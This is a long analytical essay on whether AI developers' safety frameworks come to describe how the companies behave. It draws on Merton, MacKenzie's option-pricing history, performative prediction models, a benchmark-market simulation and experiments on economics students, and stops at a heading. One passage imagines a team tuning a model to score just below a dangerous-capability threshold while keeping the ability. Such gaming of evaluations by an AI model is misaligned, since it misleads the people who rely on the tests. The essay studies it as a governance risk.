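# Self-fulfilling effects of safety frameworks adopted by AI developers and regulators

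## Safety frameworks and the ways a description can change an organisation

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which abilities of its models it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if they appear. Companies have published such policies since September 2023, and regulators have begun to require them. A framework has a self-fulfilling effect if adopting it makes the company more like the document's description of it. A policy that began as an aspiration may then become a reasonably accurate description of how the company handles dangerous models. Without this effect, any close match between policy and conduct has another cause, and may not last once following the policy becomes expensive.

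METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Thresholds usually come with if-then commitments, promises that if a model reaches a given capability, the company will have a given safeguard in place. In a typical commitment, Amazon says that its development team will apply appropriate safeguards when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold.

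A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that a chatbot is safe to release to the public because it cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. The evidence might be trials in which novices who used the chatbot did no better than those who used a search engine.

A principal-agent description, which comes from economics, applies to a relationship in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests and information differ from its own. A regulator who depends on a developer's own test results is a principal, since the developer knows more about the model and earns money by releasing it. Frameworks and safety cases describe a developer as it would like to be, but a principal-agent description presents it as a party that may exploit what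 others cannot see. A regulator who adopts that description therefore has no reason to hope that it comes true.

### A rule that reads like a description

OpenAI writes in its framework, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" the associated risks are sufficiently small. The sentence is phrased as a description of the company's habits, like "we do not eat meat", but it works as an instruction to staff and a promise to outsiders. If OpenAI deployed such a model without meeting that condition, people would accuse it of breaking its word rather than of describing its habits inaccurately.

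But the sentence is also meant to inform people how OpenAI decides, and much of the surrounding text in these documents does only that. Microsoft writes that it uses qualitative thresholds to help classify models. xAI lists metrics that it "may utilize", which describes a practice but binds the company to very little. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that "describes" its approach, so the framework must both inform the public and bind the developer.

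The fact that a company obeys its rule is poor evidence on its own of a self-fulfilling effect, because the company might have done the same without a policy. The rule also covers only one decision, while the framework as a whole describes how the company decides, with tests that find the abilities that matter and managers who read the results before they set the launch date. A company can delay a launch when its rule requires it and still work nothing like the organisation the framework describes.

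### Merton's bank and MacKenzie's grades

The sociologist Merton explained the idea with a parable in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing, and a large part of its resources is liquid. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten others, and within two days the bank fails. The rumour was false when it began, but the withdrawals made it true. Merton noticed that this also makes the original error hard to see, because whoever spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof that they were right. A safety framework could mislead a newcomer in the same way. If a company behaves as its policy describes three years after adopting it, the policy will look as though it was accurate from the start.

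Merton mentioned the opposite case in a footnote and called it the suicidal prophecy. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses the usual example, in which an agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and use their land for something else, so the glut never arrives.

Merton's definition needs tightening before it can be applied to a company. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) sets two conditions. First, a different belief would have produced a different outcome. For example, if the teacher had thought the pupil mediocre, the pupil would have done worse. Second, at least some of the people involved must get the order of causes wrong, thinking the belief merely reflects how things already were. Driving on the left in Britain fails the second condition. Drivers know that they keep left only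 because everyone else does, and they switch sides easily in France.

By that standard most obedience to a safety policy fails too. A launch manager who waits for a safeguard because the policy requires it knows perfectly well why she is waiting. Biggs allows, though, that the matter is less clear when people act on a theory of society, since they may be partly aware of their own role in bringing it about. Safety frameworks seem to me*

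et* that description. Staff know that someone wrote the policy, and may still come to regard its picture of the company as simply what the company is like. The wider sense of "self-fulfilling", which suits frameworks better, keeps the counterfactual condition and drops the requirement of a mistake.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie used that wider sense when he studied how economic models, including a formula for pricing options, affect the markets they describe. MacKenzie (2006) distinguished grades of what he called performativity, and Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, quotes his definitions in full. The third grade is named after another sociologist, Barry Barnes.

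| Grade | MacKenzie's definition | Counterpart for a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | An aspect of economics (a theory, model, procedure, data set) is "used by participants in economic processes, regulators, etc." | Staff run the tests and cite the thresholds |
| Effective performativity | Its practical use "has an effect on economic processes" | Some decision differs from what it would have been |
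| Barnesian performativity | Its practical use makes economic processes "more like their depiction by economics" | The company decides more as the framework describes |
| Counterperformativity | Its practical use makes them "less like their depiction by economics" | The company decides less as the framework describes |

MacKenzie treats effective use as a subset of generic use, and Barnesian use as a stronger case of effective use. Ortmann, in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, doubts that the distinction between generic and effective use holds, because when participants in a process adopt a theoretical model, they change their behaviour and therefore the process they make up. The objection applies to safety frameworks, since a company that runs a new test is already doing something new. MacKenzie's criterion compares the process with the theory in use to the process without it,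 so applying it requires specifying the process first. For a safety framework, the natural candidate is the decision to train, secure or release a model. A new test does not change that process if no such decision depends on it.

Harel also requires that people react to the content of the prediction. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors cover the prediction because it might interest readers, without believing or disbelieving it, and their coverage brings the total up to the predicted number even though nobody acted on what the prediction claimed. Similarly, a company that hires twenty people to write and administer a framework employs more safety staff afterwards, whatever the framework contains.

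### Causing a fact and constituting it

Mäki objects to MacKenzie's use of "performativity" because the word already had a meaning. The philosopher J. L. Austin used "performative" for utterances such as "I promise" or "I apologise". Saying "I promise", in suitable circumstances, constitutes a promise rather than causing one. Economic models do not constitute prices in this way. People learn about a model, find it persuasive and change what they do, and after many such steps prices may move, which is ordinary causation. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford accept the point and contrast traders who use a model with a medieval monarch who makes a man an outlaw by declaring him one.

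A company can make some statements about itself true through a formal decision. If a board with the proper authority votes to appoint a safety officer, the company then has a safety officer, but no vote can make its models safe. A single clause often involves both kinds of fact. For example, OpenAI writes that an internal group reviews and approves its threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. The group's approval changes a threat model's status within the company but has no bearing on whether it is correct.

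Mäki also observes that a promise to pay 100 euros is completely a promise to pay 100 euros, whereas Barnesian performativity requires only that the world come to resemble the model more closely. Similarly, a company either has a safety officer or doesn't, but it can take test results a little more seriously than it did last year. An outsider who checks for posts, committees and signed documents may therefore find full compliance within weeks of a framework's adoption, before anything else has had time to change. These constituted facts can still matter later, because, as Mäki points out, long causal chains contain constitutive links. For example, an officer whose appointment gives her the power to delay a launch may later use it.

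### One policy and six possible histories

Suppose a firm announces in January that any model able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help will ship only with a filter that blocks requests for such attacks. In October the firm finishes a model with that ability.

Reshaping is a change in an organisation's conduct that would not have happened without the description it adopted. It is self-fulfilling when it makes the organisation more like that description. Suppose a firm announces a safety policy in January that requires a filter against attacks. Before then, product managers set the launch dates and nobody was working on a filter. The firm now assigns engineers to it, and in October the managers postpone a launch they would otherwise have gone ahead with, because too many attacks still get through. There would be stronger evidence of a self-fulfilling effect if the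 same managers held back an AI model the following spring because of an alarming ability that the policy does not mention, since they could not simply be following its rules.

A self-defeating effect occurs when a description changes an organisation so that it fits the description less well. For example, the team might learn that its launch date depends on the score in the official test for X. Engineers who used to probe new models informally stop doing so, and the team adjusts the model until it scores just below the threshold while keeping most of the ability. The firm then releases the model without Y, and is worse at noticing X than it was before it had the policy. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain commitments to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, a precaution against low scores of this kind.

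MacKenzie and Bamford describe a close parallel in finance. Before the banking crisis of 2007–08, credit-rating agencies let banks download the software that rated packages of debt. Banks used it to search for the highest-yielding package that would still earn a high rating, which in practice meant the riskiest one. Actual default rates on one class of mortgage securities were around a hundred times higher than Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006. MacKenzie and Bamford consider the assumptions defensible on the evidence of the time and argue that the banks' use of the model undermined them, though they call their causal claims somewhat tentative. A safety framework is likewise self-defeating only if its use causes the failure. If a developer releases a system without a promised safeguard merely because a rival launched first, it has broken its word, but its conduct is not evidence of a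 self-defeating effect.

Organisations sometimes adopt a description intending that its use will make it less true. MacKenzie and Bamford's example is the clearing house for American options exchanges, which adopted a risk model that treats extreme price movements as fairly likely. A model that treated them as very rare would have led it to demand large sums from traders right after a shock, which would have deepened the shock. Threat models in a safety framework are similar, because a developer describes a catastrophe in order to prevent it. The developer hopes that the rest of the framework, which describes how the company behaves, will be self-fulfilling.

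Symbolic adoption means keeping a formal policy for display while the work goes on as before. For example, a firm might publish a safety framework and convene a committee, but receive the test report only after the launch team has set a date, file it, and release the model with a filter that nobody has tried to break. Van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that the effect of a scientific prediction depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it and whether it is relevant to them. If the same is true of company policies, a framework that only the policy department reads will have little effect on the people who set launch dates.

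Symbolic adoption can also go unnoticed because a firm cannot break the commitment "no model with capability X ships without Y" until it has a model with X. Until then, a clean record does not show whether the firm intends to keep the commitment.

With codification, the firm writes down what it already does. For two years before anyone drafted a policy, its managers had been holding models back until their filters worked, and in October they do so again. Their conduct matches the policy, but the policy did not change it. Biggs contrasts this case, in which the belief follows the reality, with the self-fulfilling prophecy. But reshaping begins if the cautious managers later leave and their successors keep the practice only because it is in the policy.

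In text adjustment, the firm makes the framework match its conduct by rewriting the framework. If the filter is not ready in October, the firm might amend its policy to let monitoring of users stand in for Y, and ship on schedule. Anyone who compares the launch with the current version will find perfect compliance. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, with good reason, because a company may discover that its test for X measured the wrong thing. Even an honest revision of that sort can improve the match without any change in how the firm behaves, so readers need the dated earlier versions to see what happened.

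Selection can make a framework seem to change behaviour when firms are compared, because careful organisations may be more likely to adopt one. If a developer with a framework postpones its launch and a developer without one ships, the first developer's caution may explain both its framework and the delay. Selection differs from codification in that the careful firm need not already have had the practice its framework describes, as long as it would have worked one out when the need arose.

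An outsider who sees only the October postponement cannot tell a self-fulfilling effect from codification or selection, because they differ in what the firm would have done without the policy. Different parts of a long framework may also relate to the firm's behaviour in different ways. The testing routine may be a habit the firm later wrote down, and the filter may exist because of the policy, while the clause about halting development may never have been applied because nobody has yet had to decide whether to honour it.

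## Theory of how a model becomes true through use

Economists have compared the prices given by a formula for stock options with the prices traders paid. The formula became more accurate while Chicago traders used it, and less accurate again after 1987. Nobody can yet measure in a similar way, year by year, how far an AI company's conduct departs from its safety framework.

### The option formula in Chicago

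An option gives its holder the right, without the duty, to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a fixed date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such a right should cost. For an option to buy, it reads:

price = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is today's share price, K the fixed price in the contract (the strike price), T the time left in years, r the interest rate on a riskless loan and N the cumulative normal distribution. A trader can look up everything except σ, the share's volatility, which measures how widely its returns swing. She can run the formula backwards to find the σ that would produce an option's market price, which traders call the implied volatility. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same end date should have the same implied volatility,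 because they all depend on the volatility of that one share.

*An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) traces how closely market prices matched the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula over three decades. Black and Scholes first tested the formula against a New York broker's diaries and found only a rough match. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, and Scholes's student Dan Galai found that its early prices were even further from the formula than New York's. By the second half of the 1970s, the gap was economically insignificant. *When do Theories Become Self-fulfilling?* (Marti and Gond, 2018) cites the economist Mark Rubinstein's figure of less than one per cent for the mid-1980s.

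Traders closed part of this gap by trying to profit from it. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to look for two options on the same share, one overpriced and one underpriced according to the formula. They sold the overpriced option and bought the underpriced one to limit their risk. Selling pushed the high price down, buying pushed the low price up, and the two implied volatilities moved closer together. This trading reduced the discrepancy that economists measured when they tested the formula.

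The formula also rests on assumptions about the market, some of which became more accurate over time. Black and Scholes assumed that trading costs nothing, that investors can borrow the full price of a share at the riskless rate, and that they can sell borrowed shares without penalty. In 1973 commissions were high, and a Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit. MacKenzie attributes the later change partly to technology and free-market campaigners, but he also finds that the formula helped. The exchange's lawyer recalled that it ended the complaint that options were gambling. Use of the formula also helped make the borrowing assumption true for professional option dealers, who gained an exemption from Regulation T that let them borrow the whole cost of their shares if they held roughly the number the formula prescribed.

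The American stock market's fall on 19 October 1987 was almost impossible under the formula's assumptions about share prices. MacKenzie quotes a calculation that put the probability of that day's fall in one index future at 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The crash nearly bankrupted a chain of option dealers, and the formula has fitted the market less well ever since. Implied volatility now varies with the strike price, a pattern known as the volatility skew, so insurance against a crash costs more than the formula predicts. MacKenzie tentatively suggests that the skew is the market's collective defence against another such crash.

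In a later article, MacKenzie raises the possibility that option theory helped cause the crash. Many funds had bought "portfolio insurance", an application of the theory under which they sold shares as prices fell, and their selling may have deepened the fall. If so, the best example of a self-fulfilling model was also partly self-defeating, because using the formula helped to end its accuracy.

### Did traders merely learn the right price?

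In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue that the formula succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it to find mispriced options. They reject the rival view that the formula was correct all along and traders were slow to discover it. MacKenzie's main evidence against that view is that the formula's fit worsened in 1987, whereas a formula that was simply correct should have stayed correct. This argument works against the view that the formula holds at all times. It has less force against the view that the formula suits calm markets, because the fit could then have improved as markets calmed and worsened with the crash, whether or not traders used the formula.

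Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, compared option prices from before the formula existed with modern ones and found the same qualitative patterns in both, including the skew. Price levels did move much closer to the formula. But the largest change, a sharp fall in implied volatility relative to how much share prices actually moved, was visible as soon as the Chicago exchange opened. That timing suggests that the exchange, which brought many competing dealers together, mattered at least as much as the formula. MacKenzie can answer that the formula gave dealers the confidence to sell options more cheaply and made the exchange respectable enough to grow. This is plausible, but it means that much of the formula's effect came through its influence on regulators rather than its use by traders. The same difficulty arises if a company adopts a safety framework and opens a testing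 laboratory in the same month, because the laboratory might have changed the company's launches without the framework.

Use could not have made just any formula accurate. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns that "performed" can mean too little, since people produce every market by what they do. He contrasts this with the opposite extreme, which MacKenzie calls crude, that any formula would have come true if enough authorities had backed it. Sellers using a formula that gave half the workable price would have lost money until they abandoned it. Use improved the fit of the Black-Scholes formula partly because the formula was already close enough to be profitable.

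A Chicago trader did not need to believe the theory or want it to come true, because each departure from it was a chance to make money. An engineer who notices that her AI company is departing from its safety framework gains nothing by pointing this out, and may be worse off for doing so. Unless a regulator, an insurer or the company itself rewards people for closing the gap, a framework lacks the strongest incentive that traders had in Chicago.

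### From the trading floor to the company

Without arbitrage, a description has to change an organisation in other ways. The management scholars Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton described three in 2005. As Marti and Gond summarise them, a theory can reshape institutional designs, social norms and language.

If a framework describes managers as reading the test report before they set a launch date, the company can design its release system so that nobody can enter a date until someone has filed the report. Norms have changed when managers must justify skipping a test, whereas testers previously had to justify the delay. Experiments on economics students look for a similar shift in people who study a theory of self-interest. A framework's language also affects what staff find easy to say. Once they share the phrase "High capability", they can ask in a meeting whether a model has reached it, while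 a danger the framework doesn't name is harder to raise.

The release system constrains even managers who think the framework is nonsense, much as traders could use Black's sheets without having read his derivation. But it covers only the decisions that someone thought to build into it, while a norm can extend to cases the policy never mentions.

Marti and Gond turn these ideas into a sequence in which some people experiment with a new theory, their experiments produce anomalies, and the anomalies persuade others to change their practice. An anomaly here is an observable event that breaks widely shared expectations but fits the new theory. Chicago traders, for example, had expected the fastest among them to do best, and were surprised when those who used the formula made money. The sequence can stop early if people cite a theory to justify what they were going to do anyway, which for a framework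 is symbolic adoption, or if they see an anomaly and explain it away.

Marti and Gond expect people to experiment with a theory more readily when **material devices** make its abstractions visible, as Black's sheets did for theoretical prices. A safety framework needs tests that turn "meaningful help to a novice" into a result a manager can read, and such tests are more available for some dangers than others. A company with a good test for hacking skill and none for manipulation will probably change how it handles hacking without putting the rest of the framework into practice.

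Experiments are also more likely when a theory has **powerful initial backers**, because a failed attempt then does less damage to the reputation of whoever tried it. Financial economists endorsed the option formula, as did traders' manuals. Research organisations, governments and company heads have backed safety frameworks. Such backing helps a manager who delays a launch over a test result that turns out to be a false alarm. It may not help her if the chief executive publicly supports the framework but privately asks about the launch date.

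Whether experiments produce anomalies depends on the **visibility of effects**. Option traders stood face to face and could watch who was making money. In an AI company, few people see a launch decision being made, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a delay was for safety. The benefits of safety measures are even harder to see, because when a filter prevents an attack, nothing noticeable happens. A framework could produce a visible anomaly if a test showed that a model had an ability its developers had ruled out, or if a company postponed a launch and kept the customers it expected to lose.

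**Counteracting behaviour** can erase an effect before anyone learns from it. In Marti and Gond's example, an ethical investor sells a polluter's shares, but other investors buy them at a discount and restore the price. Chicago traders could hardly do this to one another, because each share had dozens of options and nobody knew a rival's exact positions. AI developers constantly face counteracting behaviour. If one company holds back a model and a competitor releases a similar one the next week, the delay has cost money without keeping the ability off the market, and colleagues may conclude that restraint is pointless. A launch team can also counteract a framework from inside the company by scheduling the dangerous-capability tests too late for the results to matter.

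People take an anomaly seriously when they are already unhappy with the status quo. In April 1978, a surge in share prices caused huge losses for option traders who relied on old rules of thumb, and pricing models began to seem indispensable. A serious accident with a released AI model could make a safety framework seem indispensable too. After several years without such an accident, staff may consider the old informal way of deciding adequate, even if the framework helped prevent one.

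Finally, people who are convinced influence how others interpret what they have seen, which Marti and Gond call **sensegiving**. Finance professors did this when they put the formula into textbooks. Suppose a test delays a launch by three weeks and the team finds a flaw that might have been harmless. The head of safety can say the system worked, and the head of product can say the company lost three weeks. New employees will learn whichever version their managers repeat.

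These conditions suggest that many AI companies will try a framework but fewer will decide differently because of it. Devices and backers exist, but the effects are hard to see and competitors can cancel them. However, the model is a weak basis for confident prediction. Marti and Gond criticise earlier research for studying only theories that succeeded, yet both of their own historical cases, the option formula and "industrial betterment", are successes. Industrial betterment was a late nineteenth-century theory that better-treated workers would make factories more productive, and by 1900 many of the largest American companies had programmes based on it. One piece of evidence for the anomaly is a journalist's report that workers in George Pullman's factory town had a middle-class demeanour, which does not measure output. Without failed theories for comparison, one cannot tell whether the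 six conditions distinguish theories that succeed from those that fail.

### Descriptions that cannot come true

In 2009 Felin and Foss objected that social reality is harder to change than accounts of self-fulfilling theories imply. According to Marti and Gond, Felin and Foss argued that objective reality and human nature limit how far a theory can make itself true. For example, some economic theories assume that people know everything relevant to their choices. Teaching and institutional design cannot give people that knowledge, so these theories stay false however many people adopt them.

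Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton replied the same year that not every theory can become self-fulfilling, but that more than one future is possible in many areas of social life. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Both accept limits, but they disagree about how much room remains within them, which varies by subject. Marti and Gond explain how a theory can fail to become self-fulfilling. For example, people who act on a theory of omniscience will still make mistakes, and observers will not see those mistakes as evidence of omniscience.

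Adopting a safety framework can make some of its statements true, but not others. "Managers read the test results before they set the release date" can become true because managers decide to do it. Whether "Our tests detect the abilities that matter" is true depends on the model and the tests, and believing it may even discourage people from looking for what the tests miss. Other statements assume skills that perhaps nobody has, such as foreseeing a dangerous ability six months before it appears.

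In *Performing theories, transforming organizations*, D'Adderio, Glaser and Pollock criticise Marti and Gond on different grounds. They argue that a theory's effects come in degrees, rise and fall, and feed back into the theory itself. They reject the idea that a theory is a self-contained object that enters an organisation and moves it through a sequence of steps. In Chicago, traders had to invent ways of calculating and build equipment to share the results before they could use the option formula. Along the way they adopted a related model by Cox, Ross and Rubinstein, and after 1987 they drew on market experience to adjust for the skew. The model they used in 1990 was therefore different from the one Black and Scholes had published.

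In *How do theories become self-fulfilling?*, Marti and Gond (2019) accept much of this and extend their model. An anomaly can lead people to revise the theory as well as their practice, as the crash did, and a theory that has come true can later lose its influence. They also develop a point from their first article, that a self-fulfilling theory need not start out false. In their account, a theory at first "works" in a few settings, and its scope grows as people try it in others. An AI company might find that its testing routine suits biological risks, then extend the routine to hacking, and later to models used only inside the company.

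The idea of scope is useful for safety frameworks because they seldom take hold everywhere at once. The idea that a model "works" is harder to apply. A pricing formula works for a trader when it makes money, and traders in Chicago made money by bringing prices into line with the formula. A safety framework can work for a company by reassuring customers and regulators without changing its launch decisions. And if a company revises its framework as it learns, an observer must decide whether to judge its later conduct by the original version or the revised one.

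### What follows when people believe a number

Perdomo and colleagues gave the feedback between a prediction and its subject a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ stand for a model that someone publishes or puts to use, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises once people have responded to it. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's error on a single observation z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

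θ* minimises, over all θ, the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ*).

A model is stable if it best fits the data that result from its own use, so retraining it on those data gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters θ change, γ how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the error can change.

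An invented example shows what this means for a safety framework. Suppose a company's compliance rate is the share of launches in which it follows its own policy, and that next year's rate depends on the rate people now believe in:

compliance next year = 0.2 + 0.6 × believed compliance

Suppose a company's compliance rate next year is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the rate people believe is current. The 0.2 represents employees who follow the policy whatever they think others do, and the 0.6 represents those who follow what they believe is normal. If the company claims that it complies in 90% of launches and everyone believes it, next year's compliance is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74%. People see this and revise their belief to 74%, so compliance falls to 64% the following year, then 59%. It settles at 50%, the only rate at which belief and compliance match, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Each year the distance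 from 50% shrinks to six-tenths of what it was.

If the company's compliance was 50% before the claim, the claim raised it to 24 percentage points above that level in the first year and 14 points above it in the second. More launches therefore had real safeguards, although the claim was never true and its effect almost disappears after ten years. If people instead keep believing the 90% figure because the company keeps publishing it and nobody checks, compliance stays at 74% indefinitely. An honest audit would then lower compliance by correcting the false belief that sustains it.

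The most accurate forecast also need not be stable. Suppose each launch either complies or does not, and someone scores the published compliance rate by its average squared error across launches. The stable rate of 50% has an average error of 0.25. If people believe a published rate of 100%, 80% of launches comply, and the average error is only 0.20 because conduct is more uniform and so easier to predict. A believed rate of 0% produces 20% compliance and the same average error of 0.20. A forecaster who anticipated her own influence would therefore publish one of these two extremes, although neither comes true. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest error, after counting its own effects, performatively optimal.

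The straight-line rule has only one resting place, so a claim can delay the outcome but cannot choose it. People may respond more sharply than that. An engineer might report a bad test result only if she expects most colleagues to back her. If many employees have a tipping point of this kind somewhere near the middle, belief will matter little when it is very low or very high and a great deal in between. A second invented rule has that S shape, with b for believed compliance:

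compliance next year = 0.1 + 0.8 × (3b² − 2b³)

Three beliefs are now self-fulfilling: about 15%, exactly 50% and about 85%. The curve has a slope of 0.6 near 15% and 85%, so small departures from those beliefs die away. At 50% the slope is 1.2, so any departure grows. A company that starts slightly above 50% ends up at about 85%, and one that starts slightly below ends up at about 15%.

| Compliance | Straight-line rule, claim of 90% | S-shaped rule, claim of 60% | S-shaped rule, claim of 40% |
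|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 74% | 62% | 38% |
| Year 2 | 64% | 64% | 36% |
| Year 3 | 59% | 66% | 34% |
| Year 5 | 53% | 72% | 28% |
| Year 10 | 50% | 82% | 18% |
| Settles at | 50% | 85% | 15% |

Under the S-shaped rule, a company stuck at 15% could publish a claim of 90%, be believed, and settle permanently at 85%. The claim would have caused the outcome and been nearly accurate. But if people discount the same claim to 45%, it fails and the company slides back to 15%. Credibility matters most near the tipping point, where a framework that staff regard as mostly sincere can lead to a very different outcome from one they regard as half sincere.

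Nobody has estimated either curve for an AI company. Both can show conduct improving at first after a believable announcement, but over the following years the effect fades under one and sustains itself without further announcements under the other. Option prices did not return to the formula after the 1987 crash. Two explanations would fit equally well: the crash pushed the market from one equilibrium to another, or traders learned something about crashes and the curve itself moved.

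### A simulated market for AI tests

Researchers can rerun a simulated history with one thing changed, which they cannot do with a real industry. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a simulation around benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. A benchmark is in effect a description of a good model, and developers who want high scores may build their models to match it.

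Six simulated developers compete over 40 monthly rounds. The simulation also includes an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Each developer's model has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting on its own. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities, plus noise. Developers cannot see the exact weights, but they infer them from their scores and divide their budgets between research, safety and product. The decisions of the developers' strategy teams, the regulator and the funders are made by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

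Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs it most resembles. They then tested the effect of keeping the evaluator's test questions and weights secret, a common remedy for training models to the test. In the ten runs with language models, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks. It widened on the other three, and did so in every run. In 50 runs with fixed rules, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks.

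The widening comes from a mismatch between the public and secret weights. The simulated clinical benchmark, for example, mainly rewards knowledge, but its secret version shifts some credit to reasoning. Developers are stronger in reasoning because most of the other benchmarks have encouraged them to invest in it, so scores rise with no added benefit to doctors. When Dave and colleagues kept the questions secret but did not change the weights, the consistent pattern disappeared.

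Two further results matter more than the headline result for whether a description changes conduct. Dave and colleagues rescored the developers' final abilities under both sets of weights and recovered the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. Rescoring their starting abilities gave the wrong direction on three. So the pattern depends on what developers built during the run in response to the whole set of tests. Secrecy itself, however, hardly altered what they built. In the runs with fixed rules, 93 to 96 per cent of the change in the gap came from the evaluator's new scoring, and the effect on ability was indistinguishable from zero on 11 of the 13 benchmarks.

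Dave and colleagues say that their simulation is a source of hypotheses and does not predict any real market. They chose the benchmark weights, defined consumer satisfaction by formula, and wrote the rules by which simulated developers learn what a benchmark rewards and improve accordingly. A run can trace the consequences of that response in detail, but it cannot show that real developers respond in the same way or to the same degree. Agreement between runs that use language models and runs that use fixed rules does not remove this problem, because both use the same scoring system.

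The simulation also leaves out the tests that developers run under their own safety frameworks. The simulated developers want high scores because scores attract customers and money. A dangerous-capability test reverses this incentive, since a high score can delay a launch. A simulation of a framework would have to give developers a reason to score low and a choice about how hard to look for dangerous capabilities. The result would then depend on how strongly the programmer assumed that a company's commitments bind it, which has to be estimated from evidence about real organisations.

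## Experiments on treating people as self-interested agents

Principal-agent theory assumes that an agent will serve its own interests unless somebody watches it or pays it not to. An employer who accepts this will set minimum targets and fines, and a student who learns it may start to expect selfishness from everyone. Either response could make people more selfish. Experimenters have looked for both effects, mostly among university students playing games for small sums of money.

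### Economics students and the prisoner's dilemma

Economics courses rely on a model in which people pursue their own gain, so economics students are an obvious group to study. In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames gave people money to divide between a private account and a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied and shared equally among the group. Each person earned most by putting nothing in the pot, although the group as a whole earned most if everyone put in everything. First-year graduate students in economics put in an average of 20 per cent of their money, compared with 49 per cent for the other participants.

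*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) points out a weakness in this comparison. The other participants were high-school students and undergraduates, half of them female, while graduate classes in economics were mostly male. *The games economists play* (Gerlach, 2017) also mentions a failed attempt to replicate the result, but lists a dozen other studies in which economics students behaved more selfishly in games with money.

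Frank and colleagues had undergraduates play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $2, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player $1 more whatever the partner does, but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The students met in groups of three, talked for a while, then went to separate rooms and chose once for each partner. The experimenters added a random sum to each payment so that nobody could work out what a partner had done. Over 267 games, economics majors defected far more often than other students.

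| Share of choices to defect | Economics majors | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| Students could promise to cooperate | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Students could not make promises | 71.8% | 47.3% |
| No promises, first two years of study | 73.7% | 53.7% |
| No promises, last two years of study | 70.0% | 40.2% |

Men defected more than women, and economics students are more likely to be men. After controlling for sex, year of study and the version of the game, Frank and colleagues still found economics majors 17 percentage points more likely to defect. But the gap almost vanished when students could promise to cooperate, even though nobody could enforce a promise or discover that a partner had broken it.

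The figures by year of study offer some evidence that training matters. Among students of other subjects, those in their last two years defected less than those in their first two, while economics majors differed little by year. But most of the gap between economics majors and other students was already present in the first two years, when it was 20 points, compared with 30 in the last two. Some of the younger students had already taken economics courses, which may explain part of the early gap. Frank and colleagues also compared different students at each stage, and the same pattern would appear if cooperative students tended to give up economics.

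Frank and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of teaching when they surveyed the same classes in September and December. Students estimated, for example, how likely they were to return a lost envelope containing $100. One introductory economics class had a teacher who stressed how the need to survive can work against cooperation. More of its students moved towards dishonest answers than in a second economics class, whose teacher, a specialist on Maoist China, emphasized such material less. The second class moved more than an astronomy class. The two economics classes had given almost the same answers in September, so the first had not simply attracted more cynical students. However, students were only predicting what they would do, and a term of economics may only have made them more willing to admit that they would keep the money. Frank and colleagues consider the evidence about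 training weaker than the evidence that economists behave differently.

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, accepted that economics students look less cooperative in surveys and games, but thought that their conduct outside those settings was a better guide. According to Frey and Meier (2003), they concluded that economics students are in fact substantially more cooperative than others. Frey and Meier found only two earlier studies that had gone beyond the laboratory. Frank and colleagues' survey of 576 professors gave mixed results. Among economists, 9.3 per cent gave nothing to charity, compared with 1.1 to 4.2 per cent in other fields, but economists reported slightly more volunteering than average and voted almost as often.

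### Selfishness or low expectations?

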